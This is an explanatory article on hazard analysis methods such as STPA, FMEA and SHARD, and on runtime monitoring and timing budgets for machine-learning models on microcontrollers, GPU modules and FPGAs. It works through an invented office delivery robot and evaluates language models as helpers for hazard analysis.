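# Hazard Analysis and Runtime Verification for AI on Resource-Constrained Edge Hardware

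## What makes AI on small devices hard to keep safe

An edge device is a computer that runs a machine-learning model where the data are collected, such as in a robot, a car, an infusion pump or a vibration sensor on a bridge. Its power, memory and processing capacity are fixed. The alternative is to send the data to a large server and wait for the answer. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (Le, Le and Vo, 2026) gives four reasons for keeping the work local: the answer comes sooner and at more regular intervals, the device keeps working when the network drops out, nobody pays to transmit continuous video, and private images stay on the device. The first two also matter for safety, because a robot about to hit someone needs an answer immediately, even if the network is down.

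Inference means running a trained model on a new input to get an output. Training usually happens beforehand, on much larger machines. To make inference fit a small device, engineers commonly use quantization, which means storing and computing the model's numbers with fewer bits, often 8 instead of 32. This saves memory, energy and sometimes time, but reduces accuracy. *Energy Measurement and Optimization of TinyML in Resource-Constrained Embedded Systems* (Almeida, Beserra and colleagues, 2026) cites one network that lost between 1.1 and 2.3 percentage points of accuracy on three chips.

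### Three sizes of device

A microcontroller is a complete small computer on one chip, used in devices such as thermostats and washing machines. The boards that Le and colleagues compare have between 256 KB and 1 MB of fast working memory and draw milliwatts. Memory is usually the first limit designers reach. MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, needs 1.7 MB at its peak even after quantization to 8 bits, so designers use smaller networks and smaller images. On the STM32H743, one of the faster chips in the class, such a network classifies a 48-by-48-pixel image in 25 ms with 40% accuracy. A larger one reaches 68% but takes 463 ms. Locating objects within an image is harder. The fastest detector takes 100 ms but has a mean average precision (the usual score for detectors, out of 100%) of only 8%, while the more accurate ones reach 35–41% but take between 1.3 and 12.8 seconds per image.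 Speed also depends on the software. The network that takes 25 ms with one inference library takes 596 ms with another on the same chip.

A board that draws less power can still use more energy if it takes longer to do the same task. Almeida and colleagues report a comparison in which the same quantized network took about 400 ms per picture at 190 mW on an ESP32 board and about 2,000 ms at 50 mW on an Arduino. The Arduino therefore used roughly 100 millijoules per picture, compared with 76 for the ESP32.

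Some newer microcontrollers include an accelerator, a part of the chip built to run neural networks quickly. *Benchmarking Energy and Latency in TinyML* (Bartoli, Veronesi and colleagues, 2025) measured one such microcontroller, the STM32N6, which has 4.2 MB of memory. Inference on four small benchmark networks took between 0.13 and 0.61 ms. Loading the input into memory took longer, 1.1 to 2.0 ms, and used more energy.

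The next size up is the embedded GPU module, a board about as big as a credit card with a graphics processor and a full operating system. Jetson AI Lab's *Introduction to Jetson* lists the Jetson Orin Nano with 8 GB of memory and a power range of 7–25 W, and the AGX Orin with 64 GB and 15–60 W. At the top of the range, NVIDIA lists its Jetson Thor modules with up to 128 GB and 40–130 W. Object detection at useful accuracy becomes practical at this size. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) reports 31 and 41 ms per image for two drone detectors on the Orin Nano, with the slower one drawing 11.4 W. In *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026), compiling a fruit detector for the chip with 16-bit numbers cut its time from about 29 ms to 6.2 ms on a faster version of that module. Going down to 8 bits added almost no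 further speed.

The remaining class is specialized hardware, which includes field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the designer can rewire for a particular network, and dedicated accelerators, chips with circuits permanently laid out for neural networks. An FPGA board such as the Kria KV260 has 4 GB of ordinary memory, according to *Feasibility of Time-Domain DNN-Based Speech Enhancement on Embedded FPGA for Hearing Aids* (2026), but the fast memory on the chip itself is far smaller. *Real Time FPGA Based CNNs for Detection, Classification, and Tracking* (2025) puts it at 38 megabits, under 5 MB, for the more expensive ZCU104. Speed varies widely with the design. *Development of embedded target detection system based on FPGA and YOLOv3-Tiny* (2026) reports 211 ms per image at 2.6 W, and *Design and Implementation of BNN-Based Object Detection on FPGA* (2026) reports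 796 ms at an estimated 2.05 W on a cheap board. *No Attention, No Problem* (2026) cites an earlier design that needed only 6 ms at 2.55 W, though aggressive quantization had cut its mean average precision from about 42% to 18%. Another design in the same review used 13.6 W to process 55 images a second.

| Device class | Working memory | Power | Time for one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | 256 KB–1 MB | tens to hundreds of milliwatts | 25–463 ms to classify; 0.1–13 s to detect objects |
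| Embedded GPU module | 8–128 GB | 7–130 W | 6–41 ms to detect objects, on the smallest module |
| FPGA board | under 5 MB on the chip, 4 GB beside it | about 2–14 W | 6–796 ms to detect objects |

The table omits dedicated accelerators because their speed depends heavily on the host computer. In the figures that Le and colleagues collect, the Hailo-8 accelerator runs a small detector about 1,000 times a second with a desktop processor as host. Attached to a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, it needs 76 ms per image. The host has to prepare each image, transfer it over a connector and sort out overlapping detections afterwards. FPGAs have the same problem. *No Attention, No Problem* mentions a tracker that reached 195 images a second on the chip but about 24 from end to end. Only the end-to-end figure matters for safety, and data sheets often give a different one.

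### An invented delivery robot

A hypothetical robot carries parcels along the corridors of an office building. It drives at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, and brakes at 1.5 m/s². Its camera feeds a person detector that runs ten times a second (10 Hz) and reliably finds people up to 2 m away. The detector runs on an embedded GPU module. A separate small microcontroller does no image processing but can stop the motors. A 100 Wh battery powers the whole robot, including the wheels.

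### Analysis beforehand, checks during operation

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines harm as injury or damage to people, property or the environment, and risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A system is safe when its risk falls below a level that society accepts for that use, so whether a robot is safe depends on where it drives and who is around it. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to harm if the surroundings are bad enough. A delivery robot moving too fast to stop within the distance at which it detects people is in a hazardous state, even in an empty corridor.

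Hazard analysis is the systematic search for hazardous states, their causes and their consequences. It belongs mainly to the design stage, and it is largely effective for ordinary software because each component has a written specification to check it against. A learned component has only its training data, which in effect serves as its specification but can never cover every input. The National Academies conclude that engineers can estimate how well a detector of unfamiliar inputs works by holding back some unfamiliar examples to test it on. But the estimate assumes that those examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the detector will meet in use, and nobody can check that assumption before deployment.

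The second half of the work therefore takes place while the system runs. A runtime monitor is a component that watches the system and raises an alarm when a condition fails. The condition may be a simple temperature limit or something less exact, such as a statistical score for how unusual an image looks. Runtime verification is a stricter form of runtime monitoring in which engineers state a property precisely, for instance "whenever the detector reports a person, a braking command follows within one control step", and a tool generates the monitor from that statement. *Towards Runtime Adaptation of Actor Systems* (2017) describes how such a monitor works when it runs alongside the system. It receives each relevant event and reaches its verdict incrementally, from the events so far.

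Hazard analysis and runtime monitoring cannot replace each other. Engineers use the analysis to decide which conditions to monitor, how soon an alarm has to come and what the robot should do next. The monitor then checks, while the robot is operating, whether the assumptions behind the analysis still hold. If the analysts never thought of glass doors, no one will have written a monitor for them. Grover, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge*, also point out that current safety monitors mostly depend on the same sensors and internal representations as the model, so a smeared lens may mislead both.

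### The safeguard uses the same machine

On a large server, an engineer can add a monitor and pay for another processor. On an edge device, the monitor and the model share the same limited processing time, energy and memory. *Towards Runtime Adaptation of Actor Systems* describes some overhead as inevitable for any monitor that runs alongside its system. Overhead can be dangerous in a machine that moves. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots controlled by models that combine vision and language, warns that the time a monitor spends on diagnosis may cause the collision it was meant to prevent.

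Suppose an engineer adds a second neural network to the delivery robot's GPU module to judge whether each camera image looks normal. The person detector then gets half the processor time and drops from ten runs a second to five, so the robot rolls 30 cm between detections instead of 15. It can still stop within the 2 m at which it detects people, but with less room to spare. On a faster robot, or after several more similar additions, the safeguard itself could create a hazard.

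How much programs interfere with each other depends on what they share. *FALCON* (2026) presents an FPGA system for driving whose computation takes a fixed number of steps whatever the camera sees. With the memory otherwise idle, one of its stages took at most 53.2 ms per image, even on deliberately awkward inputs. When three other processor cores flooded the shared memory with requests, the median rose to 65.1 ms and the worst case to 88.7 ms. A system with a 60 ms limit based on the idle-memory measurements would have missed it on more than half the images. This was a deliberate stress test, and a sensible monitor would load the memory far less. But Grover and colleagues report similar or larger slowdowns under realistic sensor traffic, with some robot-control models falling from 30 runs a second to between 6 and 12.

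Reserving a processor core for the time-critical program does not guarantee that its results arrive on time. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) found that other work on the main processor still made GPU results late, even when the program issuing the GPU's commands had a core to itself. Grover and colleagues warn that a background task such as decoding laser-scanner data may also interrupt a safety monitor, which then raises its alarm late. Chips also lower their clock speed as they warm up, which a ten-minute test on a cool bench may miss. Grover and colleagues cite sustained losses of up to 60% compared with a cold start.

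Models that respond too late can fail in different ways. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several driving models in simulation with a deadline for each decision, and the car repeated its previous command whenever a model missed the deadline. One model kept driving and collided, while another never moved. The paper therefore treats a missed deadline as grounds for excluding a model rather than lowering its score, which seems right for any machine that repeats its last command while it waits.

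Runtime monitoring can have little effect on a device's other software. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) put a monitor on a drone's flight computer, and even a simulated burst of data for the monitor to process disturbed the flight software's timing only slightly. But engineers cannot assume that adding or removing a monitor will always have so little effect. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) describes the "probe effect", in which observing a program changes its timing. It adds that removing the observing code can also upset a real-time schedule, because the remaining programs then use the processor's fast memory differently. Timing results from tests with monitors may therefore not hold if the system ships without them.

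The robot's microcontroller partly solves this problem. It has its own memory and clock, so nothing on the GPU module can slow it down. But it is far too small to run the person detector and can only check simple things, such as the robot's speed or the age of the last message from the detector.

### Why a remote server does not solve it

Engineers could move the heavy work, or a heavy monitor, to a server with more computing resources. *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* (2026) argues that engineers dismiss this option too quickly. According to the paper, network delay plus inference time must stay below the time available to react. The paper also counts the delay before a model first recognizes an obstacle. A larger model on the server might recognize a person early enough to offset the network delay.

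The delivery robot can tolerate the typical delay. Grover and colleagues report round trips of 30–80 ms over Wi-Fi 6, less than the 100 ms between two runs of the detector. But lost packets and queues occasionally make a round trip much longer, and the connection may drop entirely in a lift or behind a fire door. The robot therefore still needs a monitor on its own small device that detects missing replies and stops the wheels.

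Radio can also account for most of the energy used by the smallest devices. Almeida and colleagues cite a wearable sensor that spent 0.31 Wh on Bluetooth scanning in an eight-hour working day, nearly 38,000 times the 8.2 millionths of a watt-hour it spent on its algorithms. That scanning would use only about 0.3% of the robot's 100 Wh battery, though continuous video would use more. A sensor that has to run for years on one small cell cannot send everything to a server.

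### The order of the work

Engineers begin by identifying hazards, often with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback in a control loop. They turn the hazards into limits on time, power and memory, and then check the version of the model that will run on the chip, since quantization can change its outputs. Next, they add monitors to check rules that can be stated exactly and to detect unfamiliar inputs and corrupted weights or computations. If a language model helps control the system, they add further monitors. They then decide what counts as an alarm and which fallback, such as slowing or stopping, should follow it. Finally, they test the whole system and write the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In practice, they return to earlier steps along the way, because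 every monitor uses some of the time, power and memory they budgeted near the start.

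## Finding the hazards

STPA grew out of accidents in which every part worked. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes one such accident, involving the Mars Polar Lander. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs registered the ground, but the same sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. The software was originally meant to start after that point, but its engineers had started it earlier to even out the processor's load. It registered the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 m above the surface.

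STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. It chooses the commands using a process model, which is its stored estimate of the process's state. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) explains a lander crash in these terms. The legs vibrated, the feedback falsely indicated a touchdown, the process model changed to "on the ground", and the computer sent a command that would have been correct on the ground.

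### STPA on the delivery robot

The analysis starts with losses, meaning harm to anything the people involved value. For the robot, the losses are injury to a person (L-1), damage to the building or a parcel (L-2), and a parcel that never arrives (L-3).

Next come the hazards. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, restate the handbook's tests for a proper one. Besides leading to a loss in bad enough surroundings, it has to be a state of the whole system, not a fault in a component or a fact about the environment, and one that the system never has to be in to do its job. "The lens is dirty" therefore does not count, and neither does "the robot is moving". For the robot, an analyst might settle on these:

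- H-1: The robot moves too fast to stop before it reaches the nearest person, or within the distance at which it detects people (L-1, L-2).
- H-2: The robot stands in a doorway or on an escape route that people need (L-1, L-3).
- H-3: The robot moves while someone is loading or unloading it (L-1, L-2).

The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. A driving program on the GPU module reads the person detector's results and sends drive and brake commands to the motors. The microcontroller receives the wheel speed and the detector's messages, and can stop the motors on its own. A dispatcher sends the robot to an address.

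On an edge device, the other controllers in the GPU module also belong in the diagram. The operating system decides which program runs next and which data stay in memory. A temperature controller lowers the chip's clock speed, and a power manager switches programs off when the battery runs low. None of these has any information about people in the corridor, but each can delay the brake.

In the third step, the analysts ask when each command would lead to a hazard. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists the handbook's four possibilities: the controller does not give the command, gives it when doing so causes harm, gives it at the wrong moment, or applies it for the wrong length of time. According to *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), a full entry contains the controller, command, kind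 of error, situation and hazard.

Some arithmetic helps fill in the table. At 1.5 m/s, the robot needs 0.75 m to stop. If it detects someone 2 m away, it has 1.25 m to spare, which it covers in about 0.83 s.

| Brake command | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The driving program does not brake when a person stands in the robot's path less than 2 m ahead | H-1 |
| Given when harmful | The driving program brakes for a life-size poster of a person and keeps the robot standing on an escape route | H-2 |
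| Too late | The driving program brakes more than 0.83 s after a person has come within 2 m | H-1 |
| Too early | The driving program brakes for a distant person before the robot has cleared the lift door | H-2 |
| Ended too soon | The driving program releases the brake after 0.5 s because the detector has lost the person for one image; the robot is still moving at 0.75 m/s | H-1 |

The H-2 rows are the reason why "brake whenever in doubt" is not a sufficient rule, even for a slow robot.

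### How small hardware leads to an unsafe command

A loss scenario describes how an unsafe control action could occur, or why a correct command might have no effect. Most of the scenarios that small hardware adds involve old or late information.

Suppose the camera driver hangs. The image buffer still holds the last picture, an empty corridor, and the detector processes it again ten times a second. Every result arrives on time and reads "no person". As with the lander, the process model is wrong while the software appears to run normally. After one second the robot has rolled 1.5 m, which is more than its available margin.

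A correct result can also come too late. At the 60% slowdown from heat that Grover and colleagues cite, the detector would drop from ten runs a second to four. If memory runs short, the operating system may move some data to much slower storage (called swapping), and the detector has to wait for it to come back. This might happen once an hour and hardly change the average speed. An added monitor can also delay the detector, as the second neural network did in the earlier example, where it halved the detector's rate. A monitor that does the most computation on unusual images is a particular problem, because that is when the robot most needs a quick answer.

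The power supply can also create hazards. Pulling away on a ramp takes a lot of current, and with an ageing battery the voltage may drop far enough to reset the GPU module. If the module takes half a minute to restart, the motors may keep executing the last drive command during that time. After the restart, the process model contains its default values, and if the default is "path clear", the robot sets off before the first image arrives.

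The detector on the robot may differ from the one the engineers tested. For example, they may have tested it with 32-bit numbers, while the robot runs an 8-bit conversion that detects people in dark clothing only within 1.2 m. After subtracting the stopping distance, the robot has 0.45 m, or 0.3 s, to spare.

Finally, the power manager might switch off the image monitor at 15% charge to save power for the trip home, while the robot keeps driving at full speed. Every component would be working as its designers intended. Leveson and Thomas describe a related failure in an aircraft. Fans and valves were supposed to remove the smoke from a failing battery, but the unit that powered them shut down because the battery had failed.

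### From scenarios to requirements

The last step is to write requirements that rule out the scenarios, and a requirement is of little use unless someone can test it. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a hazard-analysis tool that flags words such as "adequate" and "timely" in a requirement as errors. The robot and the numbers below are invented, but each number comes with a test that can fail.

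To reveal when the detector reuses an image, the camera numbers every image and the detector passes the number on with its result. The microcontroller brakes the robot if it receives no higher number for 300 ms. To test this, engineers freeze the camera driver while the robot drives at full speed, and check that braking starts within 350 ms in each of 100 attempts. The number has to come from the camera, since a number assigned by the detector would keep rising even when the image was reused. The check would miss a growing queue, in which every image is new to the detector but already a second old. Detecting this delay requires time stamps and synchronized clocks.

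*Reset after a voltage drop.* A spring closes the brake whenever its control signal disappears. After any reset, the brake stays closed until the microcontroller has received ten results with increasing image numbers. To test this, engineers interrupt the power supply for 50 ms while the robot is moving at full speed, first to the GPU module and then to the microcontroller. On a level floor, the robot must stop within 1.3 m and stay still until the ten results have arrived.

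If the microcontroller receives no message from the image monitor for 300 ms, it limits the robot's speed to 0.5 m/s. At that speed, the robot stops in under 9 cm. To test this in low-battery mode, engineers feed the power manager a falling battery reading and check the robot's speed one second after the monitor's last message.

All of them rely on the microcontroller, and they say precisely what to watch for, so engineers can later turn them into monitors.

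### What other methods find

STPA is one of several hazard analyses. A presentation from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, distinguishes unreliable systems from unsafe ones. A robot with a burned-out parcel light is unreliable but harms nobody, while one that switches its monitor off at 15% charge, as designed, is unsafe even though nothing has failed.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list each component, the ways it can fail, the causes, and the effects on the whole system. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) also describes the scoring. The analysts rate severity, likelihood and detectability from 1 to 5, then multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 125. For the robot, FMEA is a good way to find a worn brake pad, a loose camera cable or a weak battery cell.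 But the analysts consider only one cause at a time, so they can miss two small problems that are dangerous only together.

Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction. Analysts start with an unwanted event, such as "the robot hits a person", and repeatedly ask what could cause it, joining the causes with AND and OR. This handles combinations of causes well, such as "the detector misses the person" AND "the power manager has switched the monitor off". But each tree covers only the event at its top, so a blocked escape route needs a separate tree.

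In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team of about five or six people goes through a design with a list of guide words and asks how each part could deviate from its intended behavior. SHARD, a version for computer systems, uses five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. For the message that carries a camera image, the team would find the overheated chip by considering "late" and the reused picture by considering "value". SHARD is probably the quickest way to find faults in the flow of data through the robot.

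ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that occur without a fault, when a function is not good enough for the situation. This matters for any system that learns from examples. According to the National Academies, a vision model can err while working as designed because of gaps in its training data, a tendency to do worse on rare cases, wrong labels, or misleading correlations. One system for telling bears from dogs, for example, relied on the snow in the background. For the robot, this analysis should identify glass doors, dark coats and a person lying on the floor as possible sources of error. It does not cover broken parts or voltage drops.

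| Method | Finds on the robot | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | The low-battery mode; the false start after a reset | Which people the detector overlooks, and how often |
| FMEA | Worn brake, loose cable, weak battery cell | Combined causes; harm without a failure |
| Fault tree | A missed person while the monitor is off | Harm unrelated to the event at the top |
| HAZOP or SHARD | Missing, late or outdated images | Problems in the overall plan rather than in one step |
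| ISO 21448 analysis | Glass doors, dark coats, people on the floor | Broken parts, resets, power loss |

Researchers disagree about whether STPA finds more than the older methods. Leveson and Thomas write that in all the evaluations made, STPA found every scenario that the traditional methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. They are advocates of the method, and for details they refer readers to presentations at STPA workshops. Sulaman and colleagues found that FMEA and STPA gave similar results for a car's collision avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes by itself. Their FMEA was broad, though, and included software defects, interface errors and missed deadlines among the possible causes. They also compared it with an STPA that Sulaman and others had published three years before, so the FMEA may have benefited from the earlier analysis. One system isn't enough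 to settle the question, but this is a braking system much like the robot's, and the result suggests that an FMEA by people who take software seriously can find nearly as much as STPA.

Combining methods is common. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, applied SHARD and STPA to a two-armed robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. Using SHARD, they found many timing problems, for instance in positioning the arms and taking the X-ray, and consistently rated wrong values, such as incorrect posture data, as highly hazardous. Using STPA, they found cases of people acting at the wrong moment, such as a radiographer accepting a posture before the patient has settled. The results cannot show which method is better at what, because the team reserved STPA for human errors from the start. The findings also changed the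 robot's specification. The first version required the robot to respond to a command in under a second, which a fast response to a premature command would have satisfied. In the revised version, the robot must first confirm that the posture is valid and the patient is ready, and the one-second limit starts only after that.

For the delivery robot, it makes sense to start with STPA, since it needs only a sketch of the design. SHARD can then cover the messages between camera, detector and microcontroller, and FMEA can cover the brake, battery and cables once engineers have chosen them. The detector needs an analysis of its performance limits in any case. A fault tree is worth the effort for collisions, where several safeguards have to fail together. A team with time for only two analyses should probably choose STPA and the analysis of performance limits, because they overlap least.

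### Adapting STPA to learned components

STPA assumes that analysts can examine each command and the logic behind it. That is harder when one neural network turns sensor readings directly into movements. Senczyszyn and colleagues tried to adapt the method to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In their version, RL-STPA, analysts split the mission into phases instead of splitting the controller into parts. They look for loss scenarios by disturbing the system and watching what happens, rather than by reasoning from a diagram.

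They tried it on a simulated delivery drone that had trained for 20 million steps. The mission had three phases: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. The published results cover obstacle avoidance. With a single tree in the way, the drone succeeded in every flight without wind, in 95% at a wind speed of 4.5 m/s, in 55% at 9 m/s and in 40% at 18 m/s. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, it succeeded in 90%. The recorded paths showed that the drone often swerved too little and, in wind, sometimes too much. The paper concludes that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with wind up to 4.5 m/s.

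That conclusion is too generous. The flights came in sets of 20, and 20 successes out of 20 are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14%. Even without wind, the easiest condition, the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 m, which the analysis had listed as a hazard. Senczyszyn and colleagues then added training in wind and a penalty for flying too close, but they leave the results for future work. The experiment shows that the method can find a weakness, but not yet whether it helps to remove one.

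The idea of disturbing the system also works well for small hardware. The list of disturbances includes images that arrive up to five frames late and motors that respond up to five time steps late. For the delivery robot, five frames would be half a second. Engineers could add a frozen image, a slower clock or a reset to the list.

Rismani and colleagues examined how well STPA as a whole fits AI by applying it to a linear model that warns of blood infections in premature babies, a reinforcement-learning program that doses insulin, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The steps carried over with changes. Their guideline, PHASE, includes losses such as privacy and creativity as well as injury. It also sets the boundary of the analysis around the process of building and using a model, because developers control the data and the design but have little control over what the model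 learns. The same component can be a controller in one setting and a controlled process in another. For example, a warning system that only advises a doctor becomes a controller if the hospital requires the doctor to follow it.

They also found a kind of loss scenario that analysts of fixed machines rarely need, in which retraining, an update or a new use changes what the system does but the safeguards stay the same. The delivery robot would face this scenario at its first software update. A retrained detector may be more accurate but slower, or may lose more accuracy in the 8-bit conversion, so the team has to repeat the analysis of every scenario that depends on the detector. The evidence for PHASE is the experience of its own developers. One researcher carried out all three analyses, experts and co-authors checked them, and the study did not compare PHASE with another method.

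### Letting a language model help

STPA is laborious. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, a diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes and lists of losses and hazards, and had it write 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Reviewers judged 39 of the unsafe control actions (78%) correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five wrong. They judged 98% of the loss scenarios correct and useful. Two earlier studies cited in the paper found that about half or less of such output was correct.

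The 98% means less than it seems to. The list of hazards included some from other systems, such as a satellite that cannot collect data, and 22 of the 50 scenarios referred to these. The reviewers marked all 22 as correct and useful, although a satellite's radio link has nothing to do with an aircraft's brakes. The example also comes from the published handbook, which the model may have seen in training.

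Tetteh and colleagues built a tool to prevent omissions. Ordinary code creates an empty slot for each pairing of a command with one of the four kinds of error, and the language model has to fill it with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies. But the model draws up the list of controllers and commands itself, so the results still varied widely, with averages from 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system across five models. The count alone does not show whether the longest list was the best or just the most repetitive. With one model, eight answers were cut off and the tool recorded them as "not applicable". The tool logs such cases, but an engineer who skims the finished table could mistake a cut-off answer for a considered judgment.

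*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) studies, among other things, extracting the elements of an STPA from a text. It reports that precision, the share of extracted items that are correct, fell steadily as the number of extraction queries rose. Asking more often is therefore not enough on its own, though a separate round of checking queries removed some of the incorrect items.

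Language models have done worst at rating the hazards. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,000 cases from industrial car projects, all about a car that produces drive force when it should not, and tested nine models, including GPT-5.5. Safety engineers had rated each case for severity, how often the situation occurs and how well people could still control the car. A fixed table converts these ratings into a safety level. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 for predicting the level, on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally. When the models had to write out their reasoning first, their mistakes became more dangerous. The share of cases they wrongly put in the lowest level, which calls for no special safety measures, rose from 14.9% to 41.0%.

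Wu and colleagues conclude that the models describe hazards well but rate them badly. Their scores support the claim about rating but not the one about describing, because the models nearly always identified the people at risk but scored at best 0.2 out of 1 on the chain of events leading to the hazard. Newer models may do better. For now, a language model is useful for suggesting entries that the engineers have overlooked, provided that they first draw the control diagram themselves and then read all of the model's output.

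### Objections to STPA

Critics object that STPA produces no probabilities, so nobody can use it to tell whether a robot is safe enough. Leveson and Thomas reply that probabilities only make sense for random events, and that software and people do not fail at random. They add that such estimates can be badly wrong. The maker of an aircraft battery expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

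For example, suppose the delivery robot's detector misses a person in one image out of 100. The robot takes about eight images while it covers the 1.25 m it has to spare. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the person in all eight would be 0.01 to the eighth power, or one in ten million billion. But a detector that misses a dark coat in one image will probably miss it in the next, so the true chance could be close to one in 100.

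The reply is incomplete, because engineers can measure how often the detector misses a person entirely rather than in a single image, and whoever approves the robot will want that figure. A team with 80 unsafe control actions also needs to know which to deal with first. A 2023 guide to STPA from VTT, a Finnish research center, includes a section on prioritizing the results, which suggests that users want a way to do this. It makes sense to use STPA to decide what to measure and tests to measure it.

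A second objection is that nobody can show that an STPA is complete. Senczyszyn and colleagues concede this for their version, which may miss rare cases however systematic the tests are. Defenders answer that STPA at least makes gaps visible, because the table lists four kinds of error for every command and an empty cell stands out. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) extends the idea to loss scenarios, giving them a fixed structure meant to let reviewers check them for completeness. This is an advantage over brainstorming, but it only makes the analysis complete relative to the diagram. If nobody draws the power manager as a controller, the table will have no cell for "switches the monitor off while the robot drives at full speed". Reviewers should therefore spend at least as much time on the diagram as on the table.

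The third objection is that STPA does not look inside a neural network, and both adaptations leave that problem largely unsolved. The developers whom Rismani and colleagues consulted had little insight into what their models had learned, and Senczyszyn and colleagues could link failures to conditions such as wind but could not explain them from inside the network. Many requirements do not depend on such an explanation. For example, the microcontroller has to brake when the images stop changing, whatever happens in the detector. The gap matters much more when the detector might miss a person in a dark coat, because the analysis covers that case only with the line "the detector misses a person". To find out who is likely to be missed, engineers have to test the detector on many different people, in the corridors and the light where the robot will drive.

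## Setting limits on time, power and memory

In many of the loss scenarios, the brake command comes too late. To turn these scenarios into testable requirements, engineers have to work out how much time the robot has and how much each step may use.

### The reaction-time budget

The reaction-time budget is the longest time allowed between a dangerous event and the start of the protective action. For the delivery robot, the event is a person coming within 2 m. At speed v and deceleration a, the robot needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, which is 0.75 m at 1.5 m/s. The earlier figure of 0.83 s would leave no gap between the stopped robot and the person. A margin of 0.2 m leaves 1.05 m to travel before braking, which takes 0.70 s. The engineers allocate 600 ms of this and keep 100 ms in reserve.

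| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the next image | 100 ms |
| Capturing and transferring the image | 50 ms |
| Running the person detector | 100 ms |
| Checking the image with a monitor | 50 ms |
| Confirming the result on two further images | 200 ms |
| Brake taking hold | 100 ms |
| Total | 600 ms |

The first step allows for a person who walks out just after the camera takes an image. The confirmation keeps a single false detection from stopping the robot, and how long it takes depends on the alarm rule. The monitor runs on the main processor while the GPU starts on the next image, which avoids the slowdown in the earlier example, where two networks shared the GPU.

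Suppose a more accurate detector takes 250 ms. The total rises to 750 ms, which is 50 ms over the limit, so the robot has to drive more slowly. The highest safe speed solves vt + v²/2a = 1.8, where t is the total reaction time in seconds and 1.8 m is the detection distance minus the margin. For t = 0.75, that speed is about 1.46 m/s.

That loss is small only if the GPU module works on several images at once and still delivers a result every 100 ms. If it handles one image at a time, results arrive only every 250 ms. The wait for the next image then grows to 250 ms and the confirmation to 500 ms, which brings the total reaction time to 1.2 s and lowers the highest safe speed to 1.14 m/s. Each extra millisecond in the detector then adds 4 ms to the reaction time, and the robot has to slow down if the detector takes more than 125 ms.

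### Mean, P99 and worst case

Running times vary, so a designer who sets a limit of 100 ms has to state which running time it applies to. The mean gives little information about the slow runs. P99 latency is the time within which 99% of runs finish. At ten images a second, the robot processes 288,000 images in eight hours, and 2,880 of them would take longer than the P99. The worst-case execution time is an upper bound on how long a task can take on given hardware, whatever the input.

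*Real-Time Aware IP-Networking for Resource-Constrained Embedded Devices* (2024) describes two ways to find a program's worst-case execution time. In static analysis, a tool finds the program's longest path, counts the instructions along it, and converts the count into time using the processor's clock speed and the cycles each instruction needs. The alternative is to run the program on the real hardware and record the longest time it takes. This is more practical for complex programs, but the test may miss the worst case.

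Static bounds on execution time are safe but often much too high, according to *From Tracepoints to Timeliness* (2025), because caches and interacting processor cores are hard to model exactly. Probabilistic methods offer a compromise by fitting a distribution to measured times and extrapolating to delays too rare to observe. The result is valid only if test conditions match those in use, so measurements on a cool, idle robot would be a poor guide to delays on a hot, busy one.

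### Bounds on simpler processors

An ordinary neural network suits static analysis better than most programs do, since it performs the same multiplications in the same order for every image. The difficulty comes mainly from the hardware, but on a simple microcontroller core such as the Cortex-M4, most instructions take one cycle. *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026) predicts how long each layer of a network takes on such chips by counting the instructions for moving data, computing and looping. The result is an estimate, not a bound. The paper also found that counting a model's arithmetic operations, a common shortcut, does not predict its speed well enough.

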